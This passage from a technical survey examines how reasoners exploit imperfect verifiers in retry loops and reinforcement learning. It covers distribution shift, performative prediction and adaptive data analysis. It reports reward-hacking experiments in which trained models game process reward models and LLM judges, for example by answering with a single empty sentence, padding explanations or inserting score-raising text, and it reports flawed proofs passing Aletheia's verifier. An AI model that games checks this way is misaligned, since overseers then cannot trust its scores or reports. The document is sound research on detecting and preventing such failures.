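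On GSM8K, search guided by a process reward model beat plain sampling by more than 20 percentage points when each produced a single completed solution. With 16 solutions, the search was behind, and with 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On MATH, it trailed by nearly 30 points with 32 solutions.

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any of the completed solutions is right, so false acceptances at the end cannot explain these results. The verifier had dropped every promising partial solution before it was completed. Yu, Li and Wang traced 77% to 89% of failures to this in searches guided by another kind of verifier, which estimates the chance of reaching the right answer. In a retry loop, a false rejection usually means one more try, but beam search never goes back to a partial solution it has dropped, so a few bad rankings can leave the problem unsolved.

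The losses were greatest on difficult problems, where search should be most useful, and tended to grow when the test problems were unlike the training ones. On the hardest level of MATH, search using the verifier that estimates the chance of success trailed plain sampling by 23.9 points at 32 solutions. When Yu, Li and Wang left that level out of the training data, the gap grew to 32.8 points.

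## When feedback shapes the next attempt

A reasoner that starts afresh after every rejection uses nothing from the verdict except the fact that it has to try again. A language model can do more than this. It can take in the verdict, find the step that failed, and write its next attempt accordingly. Balcan and colleagues (2025) argue that this feedback can itself cause a distribution shift. Their argument runs as follows:

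1. The guarantee for a simple verifier covers traces drawn from D.
2. A rejection identifies the first faulty step, so the reasoner knows what to change.
3. The replacement that the reasoner writes depends on that information.
4. The revised trace therefore need not be a draw from D.
5. The guarantee therefore need not cover the revised trace.

A low error rate on D doesn't establish whether the verifier will judge the revised trace correctly. A verifier that has learned the right rule will be right about revised traces too. Whether a retry loop goes wrong depends on which errors the verifier still makes and whether the reasoner's revisions trigger them.

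### The shortcut gets through

Suppose a verifier for the four-state puzzle permits the three legal moves and the illegal shortcut from A to G. Its error rate on D is zero, because D contains only the correct solution, S-A-B-G, and a trace that starts with the illegal move from S to B.

Now suppose that D produces its two traces equally often, and that the reasoner's first attempt is a draw from D. After a rejection, the reasoner picks at random among the moves from its current state that it hasn't tried yet. Half the time, the first attempt is S-A-B-G, which passes. The other half of the time, the loop goes like this:

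1. The reasoner proposes S to B, and the verifier correctly rejects it.
2. The reasoner tries S to A or S to G. The verifier correctly rejects S to G, so the reasoner ends up at A either way.
3. From A, the reasoner can try S, B or G. The verifier rejects the move back to S and accepts the other two, so the reasoner takes whichever of B and G it happens to try first.
4. If that is B, the reasoner goes on to G legally, and the loop returns S-A-B-G. If it is G, the trace is complete, and the loop returns S-A-G.

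The loop therefore returns the illegal solution in half of the runs that include a rejection, or a quarter of all runs. The verifier judges every move correctly until it accepts the shortcut. A false acceptance therefore doesn't require an earlier wrong verdict, although one, such as a false rejection, can also lead to it.

### Objections to the argument

D might already include revised traces. A developer could run the reasoner against an early verifier, collect everything the reasoner writes after a rejection, and have an oracle label the results. In the puzzle, including S-A-G in the training set, with its second step labeled faulty, rules out every verifier that permits the shortcut.

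But the reasoner wrote the revisions in such a training set in response to the early verifier. The newly trained verifier gives different verdicts, so the reasoner will write different revisions. Even after the verifier learns to reject the shortcut, the training data don't determine its verdict on four other illegal moves (S to G, A to S, B to S and B to A), and it may permit any of them. Each time it permits one and an oracle labels the move, retraining teaches the verifier to reject it, so none remain after at most four more rounds. A puzzle with 100 states has 9,900 moves and could take far longer. Having an expert give the verdicts while the traces are collected doesn't solve the problem either, because the reasoner will later respond to the learned verifier's verdicts, including the mistaken ones.

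*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies the general form of this circularity, in which a model's predictions change the data that arrive later. In its framework, the distribution D depends on the model in use, so a verifier h in a retry loop must judge traces drawn from D(h). A model is performatively stable if no other model in its class does better on the distribution that the stable model produces. Under realizability, the class contains the true verifier, which makes no errors on any distribution. A stable verifier h must therefore make no errors on D(h), which is what a retry loop requires.

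Perdomo and colleagues show when repeated retraining converges to a stable model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that any online algorithm with sublinear regret converges to stability, no matter how the data depend on the model. Sublinear regret means that, over time, the algorithm's average loss becomes no worse than the best fixed model's. Training once on a fixed D does not guarantee stability.

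The argument doesn't require the reasoner to intend to deceive anyone. The reasoner in the puzzle picks moves at random after a rejection, and the loop continues until a trace passes. This returns the shortcut in a quarter of all runs. In the deliberate version of the problem, called strategic classification, people adjust their inputs to get a better decision. Perdomo and colleagues show that this is a special case of performative prediction. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) points out that their framework makes assumptions about how smoothly the inputs move, not about what the people supplying them want.

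Intent does affect how often a reasoner returns the shortcut. A reasoner that looked for it after every rejection would return it in half of all runs, and one that looked for it from the start would return it every time.

Even a reasoner that modifies its trace only slightly, like the one Balcan and colleagues describe, can change whether a step is valid, because validity can depend on a single symbol. Changing y − 1 = 16 to y − 1 = 8 turns a correct step into a faulty one, and S-A-G differs from the correct solution by one missing state. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats adversarial attacks as another case of performative prediction, and those attacks are designed to change a model's output with as little change to the input as possible. The smoothness assumption is also hard to justify for a retry loop, since one changed verdict can lead the reasoner to an entirely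 different solution.

The important factor is how likely the edited trace is under the training distribution D. Rewording a step gives another likely trace if D contains many wordings of that step, but deleting even one state takes the trace outside D if D never contains the resulting shortcut.

### How far the guarantee stretches

This idea leads to a simple bound. Let Q(τ) be the probability that the loop returns trace τ, and suppose that for some number C,

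Q(τ) ≤ C·D(τ) for every trace τ.

Let E be the set of traces on which the verifier makes an error. Adding up the inequality over all the traces in E gives

Q(E) ≤ C·D(E) ≤ Cε.

So if the loop makes no trace more than C times as likely as it was under D, the error rate goes up by at most a factor of C.

The bound also covers a reasoner that redraws without using feedback. In the example where 68% of accepted traces were wrong, a try passes with probability 0.0293, and the loop has no limit on tries. Each trace that can pass is therefore about 34 times (1/0.0293) as likely to be the loop's answer as to be drawn on any single try. The verifier errs on 2.03% of tries, counting both false acceptances and false rejections, so the bound is 0.0203/0.0293, or about 69%. The true figure of 68% is slightly lower because ε includes false rejections, but the loop never returns a rejected trace.

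With a limit of N tries, the chance of drawing τ at least once is at most N·D(τ), so C is at most N. The same bound holds for best-of-N selection, whatever the scores are. Redrawing can therefore multiply the error rate by at most N, but this bound does not apply when feedback shapes the next attempt.

No value of C works if D(τ) is zero and Q(τ) is not, as with S-A-G, which D never produces and the loop returns a quarter of the time. Treating such traces separately still gives a bound on the error rate. If the loop returns traces that break the limit C with total probability η, the error rate is at most Cε + η. In the puzzle, ε is 0 and η is 1/4, so the bound equals the actual error rate, 1/4.

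Even when D gives every trace some probability, C can be very large, because changes at separate steps multiply. Suppose feedback makes each of 20 steps up to 1.5 times as likely as it was under D. Then C can be as high as 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. Keeping the bound at 5% would require an ε of about 0.000015. For a class of 4,096 verifiers, that takes about 750,000 training traces, compared with 1,132 for an ε of 0.01. Changing a single step can also make C large. If a step has a probability of 0.001 under D and the reasoner proposes it half the time after a rejection, C is already 500.

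Researchers in online learning use the same inequality to limit an adversary. In *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (2021), an adversary chooses the distribution of each new input after seeing everything so far, but the distribution's density can't exceed 1/σ times that of the uniform distribution. Under this restriction, a finite VC dimension is enough for online learning, just as it is for learning from independent examples. *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (2022) uses the same restriction and remarks that its results extend to any known base distribution. With D as the base, C corresponds to 1/σ, although a developer usually doesn't know D and has only samples from it.

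The corresponding result is easy to prove for a verifier that has finished training. Suppose that, whatever the problem and the earlier verdicts, the reasoner's next try is at most C times as likely as it would be under D. Then each try leads to an error with probability at most Cε, and the chance of any error in N tries is at most NCε. This bound holds even when the next attempt depends on the last verdict, but it is useful only if C is small, and nothing keeps C small.

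*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves a related limit for choosing among a model's answers with an imperfect reward model. Some loss is unavoidable for any method, and its size depends on the reward model's error and on coverage, roughly the probability the original model gives to answers worth choosing.

### Four degrees of adaptation

The size of C depends largely on how the reasoner uses the verdicts. At one extreme, it ignores them and draws a fresh attempt each time, so C is at most the number of tries.

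A reasoner can also use the record of its attempts at the current problem, as the one in the puzzle does. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan and colleagues let the reasoner's next step depend on the problem and the full transcript of proposals and verdicts. The verdicts come from the verifier in use, not from the oracle, so the verifier's mistakes influence later attempts. A memoryless reasoner is the special case in which the next step depends only on the steps accepted so far. The reasoner carries nothing over from one problem to the next.

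That last condition lets a developer test the loop as a whole, because even if C is unlimited, the loop behaves the same way on every fresh batch of problems. An oracle can check the traces the loop returns on 300 fresh problems. By the same calculation as for held-out traces, a loop that returns faulty traces on more than 1% of problems has less than a 5% chance of showing no faults in this test. This guarantee applies to the loop itself instead of D, and it holds only if later problems come from the same source as the test problems and the reasoner doesn't change after the test.

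A reasoner can learn across problems. It might keep notes on which arguments have passed, or its developer might train it further on solutions that the verifier accepted. In the puzzle, the reasoner returns the shortcut in a quarter of runs if it forgets everything between them. Once it remembers that S-A-G passed, it can start with S-A-G every time, which raises the share of faulty answers from 25% to 100%. Testing the reasoner before this change would greatly underestimate the error rate. The guarantees in *Verify to Amplify* don't cover this case, because they assume that the transcript starts empty each time.

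Adaptation is greatest under direct optimisation, where training adjusts the reasoner itself to raise the verifier's score. The puzzle's reasoner finds the shortcut by accident, but direct optimisation pushes the reasoner towards any kind of trace that scores well, faulty or not. Best-of-N selection also favours high scores, but its C can't exceed N. Training has no such limit, so a trace that the original reasoner would write once in a million attempts can become its usual answer, giving a C close to a million.

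### Questions that depend on earlier answers

Statisticians have a related problem when they reuse data. Suppose an analyst wants to use a random sample to estimate the population averages of m quantities, each between 0 and 1. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) compares fixing the list of quantities in advance with choosing each one after seeing the earlier estimates. If the list is fixed, the required sample size grows only with the logarithm of m. By the standard bound, estimating 1,000 averages to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 2,120 data points, and estimating a million takes about 3,500. If the analyst chooses each quantity after seeing the earlier estimates, and uses the sample average as each estimate, the required size can grow in proportion to m.

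One of their examples shows how this happens. The data consist of n points with d attributes, each pure noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The analyst asks whether the sample average of each attribute is positive or negative, then adds the attributes, giving each the sign of its average, and divides by √d. This combined score has a population average of exactly zero, but its expected average in the sample is √(2d/(πn)), which is about 0.8 when d equals n. With 1,000 points, a combination chosen in advance would typically be off by only about 0.03.

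The standard bound fails here because it applies to questions fixed before the data come in, and the analyst built the final question in the example from the sample's random fluctuations. Adding carefully chosen noise to the answers reduces the resulting error. Dwork and colleagues use a simple method of this kind to make the required sample size grow roughly with √m instead of m, and *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) later improved the bounds.

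*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates a similar effect on machine learning competition leaderboards, where contestants submit predicted labels and receive a score. An attacker submits random guesses, keeps the ones that score better than chance, and takes a majority vote among them. In the paper's experiment, the leaderboard used 4,000 hidden labels and gave scores to five decimal places. The attacker's leaderboard score kept improving with more submissions, but the predictions remained no better than chance on 8,000 other labels.

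Their remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only if that score beats the contestant's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise, it repeats that previous best. Most submissions then reveal almost nothing about the hidden labels, and the attack gains very little.

This kind of overfitting isn't inevitable. Blum and Hardt also examined 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality competition, and even the ordinary leaderboard showed little overfitting. They suggest that contestants who use the score only to check whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are in effect already following the Ladder.

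### What each kind of verdict reveals

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives a way to measure such feedback in bits. If all the answers so far fit into k bits, there are at most 2ᵏ possible histories. If the next analysis goes wrong with probability at most β for any fixed history, then by a union bound it goes wrong after the history that actually occurs with probability at most 2ᵏβ. When fewer answers are possible, this bound is closer to β, the bound for an analysis chosen in advance.

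We can use the same count to compare the outputs a verifier might give. Suppose a reasoner submits whole 20-step traces for one problem, and the loop stops at the first trace that passes.

- **YES or NO.** Before each new try, the history is just a row of NOs. Apart from its own random choices, the reasoner could have written out its entire list of tries in advance.
- **The position of the first error.** Each rejection has 20 possible values, so the tenth try can follow any of 20⁹, or 512 billion, histories.
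- **A score to five decimal places.** Each try has about 100,000 possible scores, so the tenth try can follow any of about 10⁴⁵ histories.

Plain YES/NO answers give the reasoner very little help in finding a verifier's faults, but they don't make a faulty verifier safe, because a list written in advance can still include S-A-G. With a score, the reasoner can also compare two rejected attempts and see which came closer to passing.

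Feedback on each step can make the search much shorter. Suppose there are 10 options at each of 20 steps, and the verifier accepts only one complete trace. A reasoner that gets a single verdict on each whole trace may have to try all 10²⁰. If it gets a verdict on each step, it can try options for the first step until one passes, then do the same for each later step, which takes at most 200 calls to the verifier. Balcan and colleagues (2025) describe this search as a way of using a good verifier to generate correct solutions. But if the one trace that a verifier accepts is faulty, the search finds it just as quickly. Giving less feedback therefore makes a verifier's weak points harder to exploit, but it also makes correct solutions harder to find.

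### Where the comparison with data analysis fails

All the analyst's questions are about the same population, and the errors arise because the analyst has only a finite sample of it. A fresh sample would accurately answer even the misleading question about the combined score. By contrast, no number of fresh traces from D would correct a verifier that permits the move from A to G.

For the same reason, the statistical remedies only partly carry over. Withholding scores can stop contestants from overfitting to the hidden labels. In a retry loop, it can slow a reasoner's search for a fault in the verifier, but the fault remains, and the reasoner may still find it by chance.

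Dwork and colleagues (2014) mention a case where adaptive questions cause no extra trouble. If the sample is large enough to give accurate answers for every function in some limited class at once, it doesn't matter how the analyst chooses among them. The theorem for simple verifiers covers every candidate in H at once, so it holds however the verifier is chosen from H, but it doesn't allow the traces to be chosen freely. A reasoner that responds to feedback can choose almost any trace, so a guarantee that holds regardless of its behaviour has to cover every trace it might submit.

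## What happens when learned verifiers are optimised against

A verifier can have faults that no reasoner ever finds. Researchers mostly use reinforcement learning to test whether reasoners find a verifier's faults. The reasoner writes many solutions, the verifier scores them, and training makes solutions like the high-scoring ones more likely. Reward hacking is when the score rises but the quality it should measure does not.

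### Training against process reward models

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small reasoner, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard high-school competition. The only reward was a process reward model's score. They ran the experiment separately with two publicly available process reward models and tracked the reasoner's true accuracy throughout.

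With Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%, or about one of that year's 30 problems. With Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The paper's headline figures, scores above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, combine the two runs.

In the Qwen run, the reasoner ended up answering every problem with the single sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Qwen's verifier is designed to find the first wrong step, and Tiwari and colleagues scored each whole trace by its lowest step score, so a trace that makes no mathematical claims scores very well. Accepting such a trace is not a false acceptance under Balcan and colleagues' definition, because a valid step doesn't have to make progress. The fault was rewarding an unfinished trace. A retry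 loop that returns only complete traces would not return this one.

The Skywork run produced elaborate but wrong solutions. Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained reasoner's solutions to 2025 AIME problems, without changing the mathematics, to measure how much of the higher score came from wording. The average score was 0.246 for the original reasoner, 0.641 after training, and 0.472 after rephrasing. So 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, depended on style. The other 57% does not necessarily reflect better reasoning, because rephrasing also preserves mathematical errors.

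The experiment did not include a comparison run that rewarded correct answers, so we can't tell how much this reasoner could have learned from a reliable verifier. It was also a hard case for any verifier, because the reasoner solved almost none of its problems and almost all of its traces were therefore faulty.

A test on ordinary solutions gave little warning about style. When Tiwari and colleagues reworded, lengthened, shortened or reordered existing solutions, the average score changed by at most 0.04 for both of the 7-billion-parameter models they tested. Yet rephrasing took 0.169 off the score of the solutions written by the trained reasoner. (Skywork's larger model was in the first test and its smaller one in the second, which may explain part of the difference.)

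They also ran an automated search for short pieces of text that raise the scores of faulty solutions. On eight solutions that the search had not used, the average score from Skywork's smaller model rose from 0.305 to 0.924. The score from Skywork's larger model rose only from 0.320 to 0.377, and the score from Qwen's model fell. Qwen's model was the most robust of the three on this test, but in training it gave a perfect score to an empty sentence, so resistance to one kind of pressure is weak evidence of resistance to another.

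### Training against model judges

Instead of a process reward model, many developers use a judge, a general language model with instructions to decide whether a solution is correct. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained reasoners with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, in 12 pairings with eight judges. The judges saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. For the smaller reasoner, four of the judges gave these results on 200 held-out problems:

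| Judge | Answers accepted, before and after | Answers correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Before training, at least 42% of the answers the 3B judge accepted were wrong, since at most 33 of every 57 could have been right. After 150 steps, at least 73% were wrong.

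Average accuracy rose by no more than 4 percentage points in any of the 12 pairings. Wang also trained both reasoners by rewarding correct answers. This raised the larger one's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judges were responsible for its lack of progress. The smaller reasoner made no detectable gain even with this reward, so its flat accuracy under the 7B judge can't be attributed to that judge. The weaker judges were still responsible for the steep falls in accuracy under them.

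The judges' false acceptance rates rose during training, although the judges themselves did not change. The 3B judge accepted 27% of the smaller reasoner's wrong answers at the start and 86% by steps 101–150. For the 7B judge, the rate rose from 16% to 47%. The acceptance formula treats this rate, f, as constant, but training shifted the wrong answers towards kinds that the judge accepts. Many were fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. In one that the 7B judge accepted, every step is right until the last line, which adds 5, 8 and 28 and gets 31 instead of 41.

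Judges that were better at separating right from wrong answers at the start tended to accept fewer wrong ones later. But a judge with high overall accuracy can still be exploited if it has one serious weakness. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied 14 kinds of empty answer that judges sometimes accept, even when shown the correct answer. Of two related judges, the one with 97.9% accuracy on ordinary answers was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, while the one with 93.3% was exploited in only one. The more accurate judge accepted some of the empty answers far more often.

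A reasoner also has to happen to produce answers that trigger a weakness before it can exploit it. Lyu and colleagues multiplied how often a reasoner produced each kind of empty answer by how often the judge accepted that kind. Reasoners came to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first kind they exploited was the one with the highest product. That kind was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six of the 12 runs.

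Even this much exploitation appeared only after Lyu and colleagues planted examples of these kinds of empty answers in the reasoner's training data, because only 19 of the original reasoner's 174,760 responses were of these kinds. Three control runs without planted examples showed no exploitation within 300 steps. There was also none in any run against xVerify, a small specialised verifier that almost never accepts such answers, or in any run on easy problems. On a hard problem, an accepted empty answer is often the only one in its batch to earn a reward, and the training method then reinforces it about 2.6 times as strongly as on an easy problem.

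Developers can also limit how far training moves the reasoner. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a 1.5B judge's scores on GSM8K rose sharply while true accuracy peaked early. A penalty for drifting from the original reasoner prevented the worst of this. A penalty on steep gradients did too, and gave better final accuracy. The drift penalty discourages the reasoner from making rare traces common, which works against the growth of C, the factor by which a reasoner can multiply a trace's probability. But the penalty limits an average over traces, so a few can still become much more likely.

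Other fixes change the verifier. During the development of *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for software agents, an agent in training learned to produce output that overwhelmed the judge, and adding a style check stopped this. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes a broader fix, in which the judge commits to its own answer before grading the candidate's. This cut the share of wrong answers the judge accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%, though it presumably helps only on problems the judge can solve.

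### Predicting the failure before training

A faulty argument can end in the right answer, so final answers are a crude check on reasoning. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) therefore built a task in which a program can score the reasons exactly. Rules allow or block a software agent's actions, and a model has to explain each decision by citing the features of the request that caused it, such as the tool involved or the user's role. Each request has ten features, and the program can go through all 124,416 possible combinations to find every smallest set of features that settles the decision. The true score is high if the explanation cites the features that matter and leaves out the rest.

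Arunkumar and colleagues then weakened the verifier in seven ways and trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each version for 150 steps. The model's true score on unseen rules started at 0.731. "Selection error" in the table is the chance, measured before training, that a verifier picks the worse of two explanations. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from separate runs.

| Verifier used in training | Selection error | Final true score |
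|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only that the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only that no relevant feature is missing | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Checks only the decision itself | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.308 | 0.641 |
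| Confuses related features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Lacks one of the rules | 0.02–0.04 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model as judge | 0.090 | 0.865 |

Two of these verifiers ignore irrelevant features, and the model learned to pad its explanations for both. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when three were enough to determine the decision. In one run, the verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667.

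The verifier that checked only the decision failed for a different reason. Almost every explanation already stated the right decision and so got the same score, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. Random misreading at a 30% rate did about as much damage as padding, but the noisy verifier's scores were also low, which would have given a developer some warning.

The language-model judge did no measurable harm. Arunkumar and colleagues had informally expected the model to exploit the judge, because at the start of training the judge scored explanations at 0.884 when their true average was 0.731. But their audit, made on the rules used for training, found that the judge ranked explanations fairly well and slightly underrated them on average. This is only one run, but it is a counterexample to the idea that training against a learned judge always does harm.

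Without a training run, the audit measures a verifier's selection error on constructed explanations and whether the verifier tends to overrate or underrate them. A short pilot then shows how often all the scores in a batch are equal, which leaves the model nothing to learn from. Together, these measurements predict which kind of failure will appear. For the same amount of misranking, verifiers that overrate did 2.3 times as much damage as verifiers that underrate. An overrating verifier gives the model something specific to learn, such as padding, whereas an underrating one mostly wastes good examples.

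The size of the damage is much harder to predict. Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software, models and settings. In all ten runs, the verifier that checks only for sufficient features reduced the true score relative to exact training, and in seven the loss exceeded two standard errors. The losses ranged from 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original experiment, and several planned tests failed to explain the difference.

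Results from mathematics and programming are mixed as well. Arunkumar and colleagues cite work by Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye that found random verifier errors tolerable up to double-digit rates. They also cite Egashira and colleagues, who injected systematic errors and saw effects ranging from slower learning to collapse. The overall error rate did not predict how severe the effect was. These findings are compatible because a reasoner can learn to trigger an error that always follows the same pattern, but not one that occurs at random.

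### From training to retrying

Nearly all of these experiments put more pressure on the verifier than a retry loop does. The reasoner learns across many problems, and each reward makes similar answers more likely on later problems. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, a kind of empty answer had received 234 to 804 rewards by the time exploitation set in. A basic retry loop stops at the first acceptance, and its reasoner carries nothing over to the next problem.

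This makes a large difference for rare faults. The original reasoner in that study gave an empty answer about once in 9,200 responses. Even if the judge accepted every one, 100 independent tries would include an empty answer only about 1% of the time. Feedback within a problem could raise that figure, but these experiments don't measure by how much.

The false acceptance rates from before training do apply to a loop that simply redraws. Wang set each judge's cut-off so that it accepted 80% of correct answers. The 7B judge then accepted 16% of the smaller reasoner's wrong answers. In early training, about 23% of that reasoner's samples were right, so by the acceptance formula about 40% of the answers that such a loop accepts would be wrong, even without optimisation. The later rise in f to 47% shows what optimisation can add, but only for a reasoner trained for a hundred steps or more.

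A model can exploit a verifier without any training. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) treats this as a separate form of reward hacking, in which the model's weights stay fixed but its outputs adapt through context and feedback. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) gives an example from search guided by a process reward model. One step required x to be at least 5 and at most −5, which is impossible, but the reward model scored it 0.973 and the search reached a wrong final answer. The example shows that a search can follow a badly scored step, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

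The work closest to the retry loop is on reasoners that revise a solution in response to a verifier's comments. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) cites evidence that these reasoners can settle on plausible but wrong solutions in mathematics. Its remedy is to train the verifier better.

### Loops that write and check proofs

The best-documented use of such loops is in mathematical research. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system with three parts, all running on a Gemini language model. A generator writes a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, a verifier checks it, and a reviser amends it. The cycle continues until the verifier approves a proof or the system reaches a preset limit on attempts.

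Separating the verifier from the generator helped the model recognise flaws it had missed while writing. Feng and colleagues suggest that a long train of thought may make a wrong solution look better supported than it is. On 30 olympiad-level problems, Aletheia returned 29 solutions with 96% accuracy. On a set of PhD-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60% of the problems, with accuracy above 82% on those it answered. It did better on both sets than Deep Think, another Gemini-based system, using the same underlying model and similar amounts of computation.

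Similar loops have worked with other models. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes one that used models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Aletheia has also produced the mathematics for a research paper without human intervention.

Aletheia did much worse on open problems. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a December 2025 run on 700 problems from a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Aletheia returned 212 solutions that its verifier marked as potentially correct. Mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of them and found 137 (68.5%) fundamentally flawed.

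A verifier that was good at judging individual proofs could still have produced this result. Aletheia returned a flawed solution to at least 137 of the 637 problems for which it did not return a technically correct one, or about 22%. A verifier that wrongly accepts 2% of faulty proofs would produce that rate after about 12 independent tries per problem. The actual number of tries and false acceptance rate may have been quite different. The model was also substantially weaker than the one that produced the benchmark results, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the contrast.

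Of the 63 technically correct solutions, only 13 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. The other 50 relied on an unintended reading that often made the problem trivial. Some of the problem statements were faulty, and Aletheia had not been given the database's conventions. Still, Feng and colleagues noticed that the system tends to choose the easiest reading when a question is ambiguous, which they compare to reward hacking. A verifier that looks only for invalid steps would find none in these solutions, as with the empty sentence in the AIME experiment.

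A later test, FirstProof, consisted of ten problems from mathematicians' unpublished research. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of the system, and each returned solutions to the same six problems. Version A had four correct solutions, one inadequate one and one with a critical flaw. Version B had five correct solutions, though two of seven experts disputed one of these, and it misread the remaining problem. Together the two versions solved all six, but that count depends on people choosing the better solution wherever the two differed, which a retry loop can't do by itself.

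The critical flaw was in version A's solution to Problem 7. The proof used a standard rule about the Euler characteristic, a number that describes a shape, without the finiteness conditions the rule needs. The proof passed Aletheia's verifier, and a separate check by Gemini 3 Deep Think then judged it fixable and revised it, but the flaw remained. On Problem 3, this second check rejected a version B solution that had passed the loop, so the loop's verifier may have wrongly accepted that solution too.

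Problem 7 also used about ten times as much computation as any problem Aletheia had solved before, partly because it took more rounds to pass the verifier. We would expect to see flawed proofs more often after many rejections, but version B's proof of the same problem was correct, and two proofs are too few to show a pattern. The published expert verdicts cover only the final proofs, so we can't use them to separate the effect of repeated tries from the effect of the verifier's feedback.

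A stricter verifier might have caught the error. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested a different checking system on version A's proof. The system rejected the proof in nine of ten runs, and in the other it marked the flawed step as valid without checking it carefully. That is a good result for a single review, but if the chance of a false acceptance really is 10% and the checks are independent, the flawed proof would pass at least one of ten checks about 65% of the time. A loop with a verifier like this would have to keep a record of rejected proofs.

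*Turing Agent* (2026) describes two newer systems, Danus and Ansatz, that keep a longer memory of intermediate claims that have passed a language model's review. Danus shares these claims among many workers in parallel, and Ansatz reuses experience from one problem on the next. A claim accepted by mistake can then end up in many later proofs, including some by workers that never saw the original argument.

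## Requiring the verifier to reject every faulty trace

If a verifier accepts no faulty trace for a problem, a reasoner can't get a wrong solution accepted, however often it tries and whatever it learns from the verdicts. Balcan and colleagues (2025) call a verifier "trustable" if it rejects every faulty trace on most problems and also accepts the correct solutions. Learning such a verifier requires a different kind of training data, and sometimes far more of it.

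### A guarantee about problems

For a simple verifier, D supplies a problem and a trace together, and the guarantee is

Pr[h makes an error on the trace] ≤ ε.

For a trustable verifier, D supplies only a problem x, and the guarantee is

Pr[h accepts some faulty trace for x, or rejects a correct one] ≤ ε.

In both cases, the learner has to achieve this with probability at least 1 − δ over the training sample.

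The word "some" makes the second guarantee much stronger. Suppose each problem has 1,000 possible faulty traces, all equally likely under D, and a verifier accepts every correct trace and exactly one faulty trace per problem. It errs on at most 0.1% of traces from D, so it is a good simple verifier. But it violates the second guarantee on every problem, and a reasoner that keeps submitting new traces will eventually find the faulty one it accepts.

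A retry loop can return a faulty trace for x only if the verifier accepts one. With a trustable verifier, at most a fraction ε of problems have any faulty trace that it accepts, so the loop's failure rate on fresh problems is at most ε. This bound holds for any reasoner, any number of tries and any kind of feedback, even if the reasoner was trained against this verifier. For a simple verifier and N independent tries, the bound was Nε, so keeping it at 5% over 100 tries required an ε of 0.0005. With a trustable verifier, an ε of 0.05 is enough for any number of tries.

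The share of returned solutions that are wrong can still exceed ε, because the loop may return nothing on most problems. If ε is 0.01 and the reasoner solves only 5% of the problems, the loop could return one faulty trace for every five correct ones, so about 17% of the returned solutions would be wrong.

### Training on every correct solution

The training data come from a gold-standard reasoner, a trusted source of correct traces. Balcan and colleagues first assume that each problem has at most k correct traces, all with T steps, and that the source supplies all of them. For example, a solver for logical constraints that always branches by the same rule could be a source with k = 1.

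Gold traces contain no mistakes, so the learner has to construct its own faulty examples:

1. Arrange the gold traces for a problem as a tree, with the problem at the root. Two traces share a path for as long as their steps agree.
2. Label every prefix that follows a path in the tree YES.
3. Wherever a path continues, take each possible next step that is not in the tree, add it to the prefix, and label the result NO.
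4. Do this for all the training problems, and output any verifier in H that agrees with all the labels.

The NO examples cover every faulty trace, even though each example leaves the tree by only one step. Every faulty trace leaves the tree at some point, and its prefix ending with the first step off the tree is one of the NO examples. A verifier accepts a trace only if it outputs YES on every prefix, so it can accept a faulty trace only if it misclassifies that example. With ten possible steps at each of 20 positions and one gold trace, there are 10²⁰ − 1 faulty traces but only 20 × 9 = 180 NO examples.

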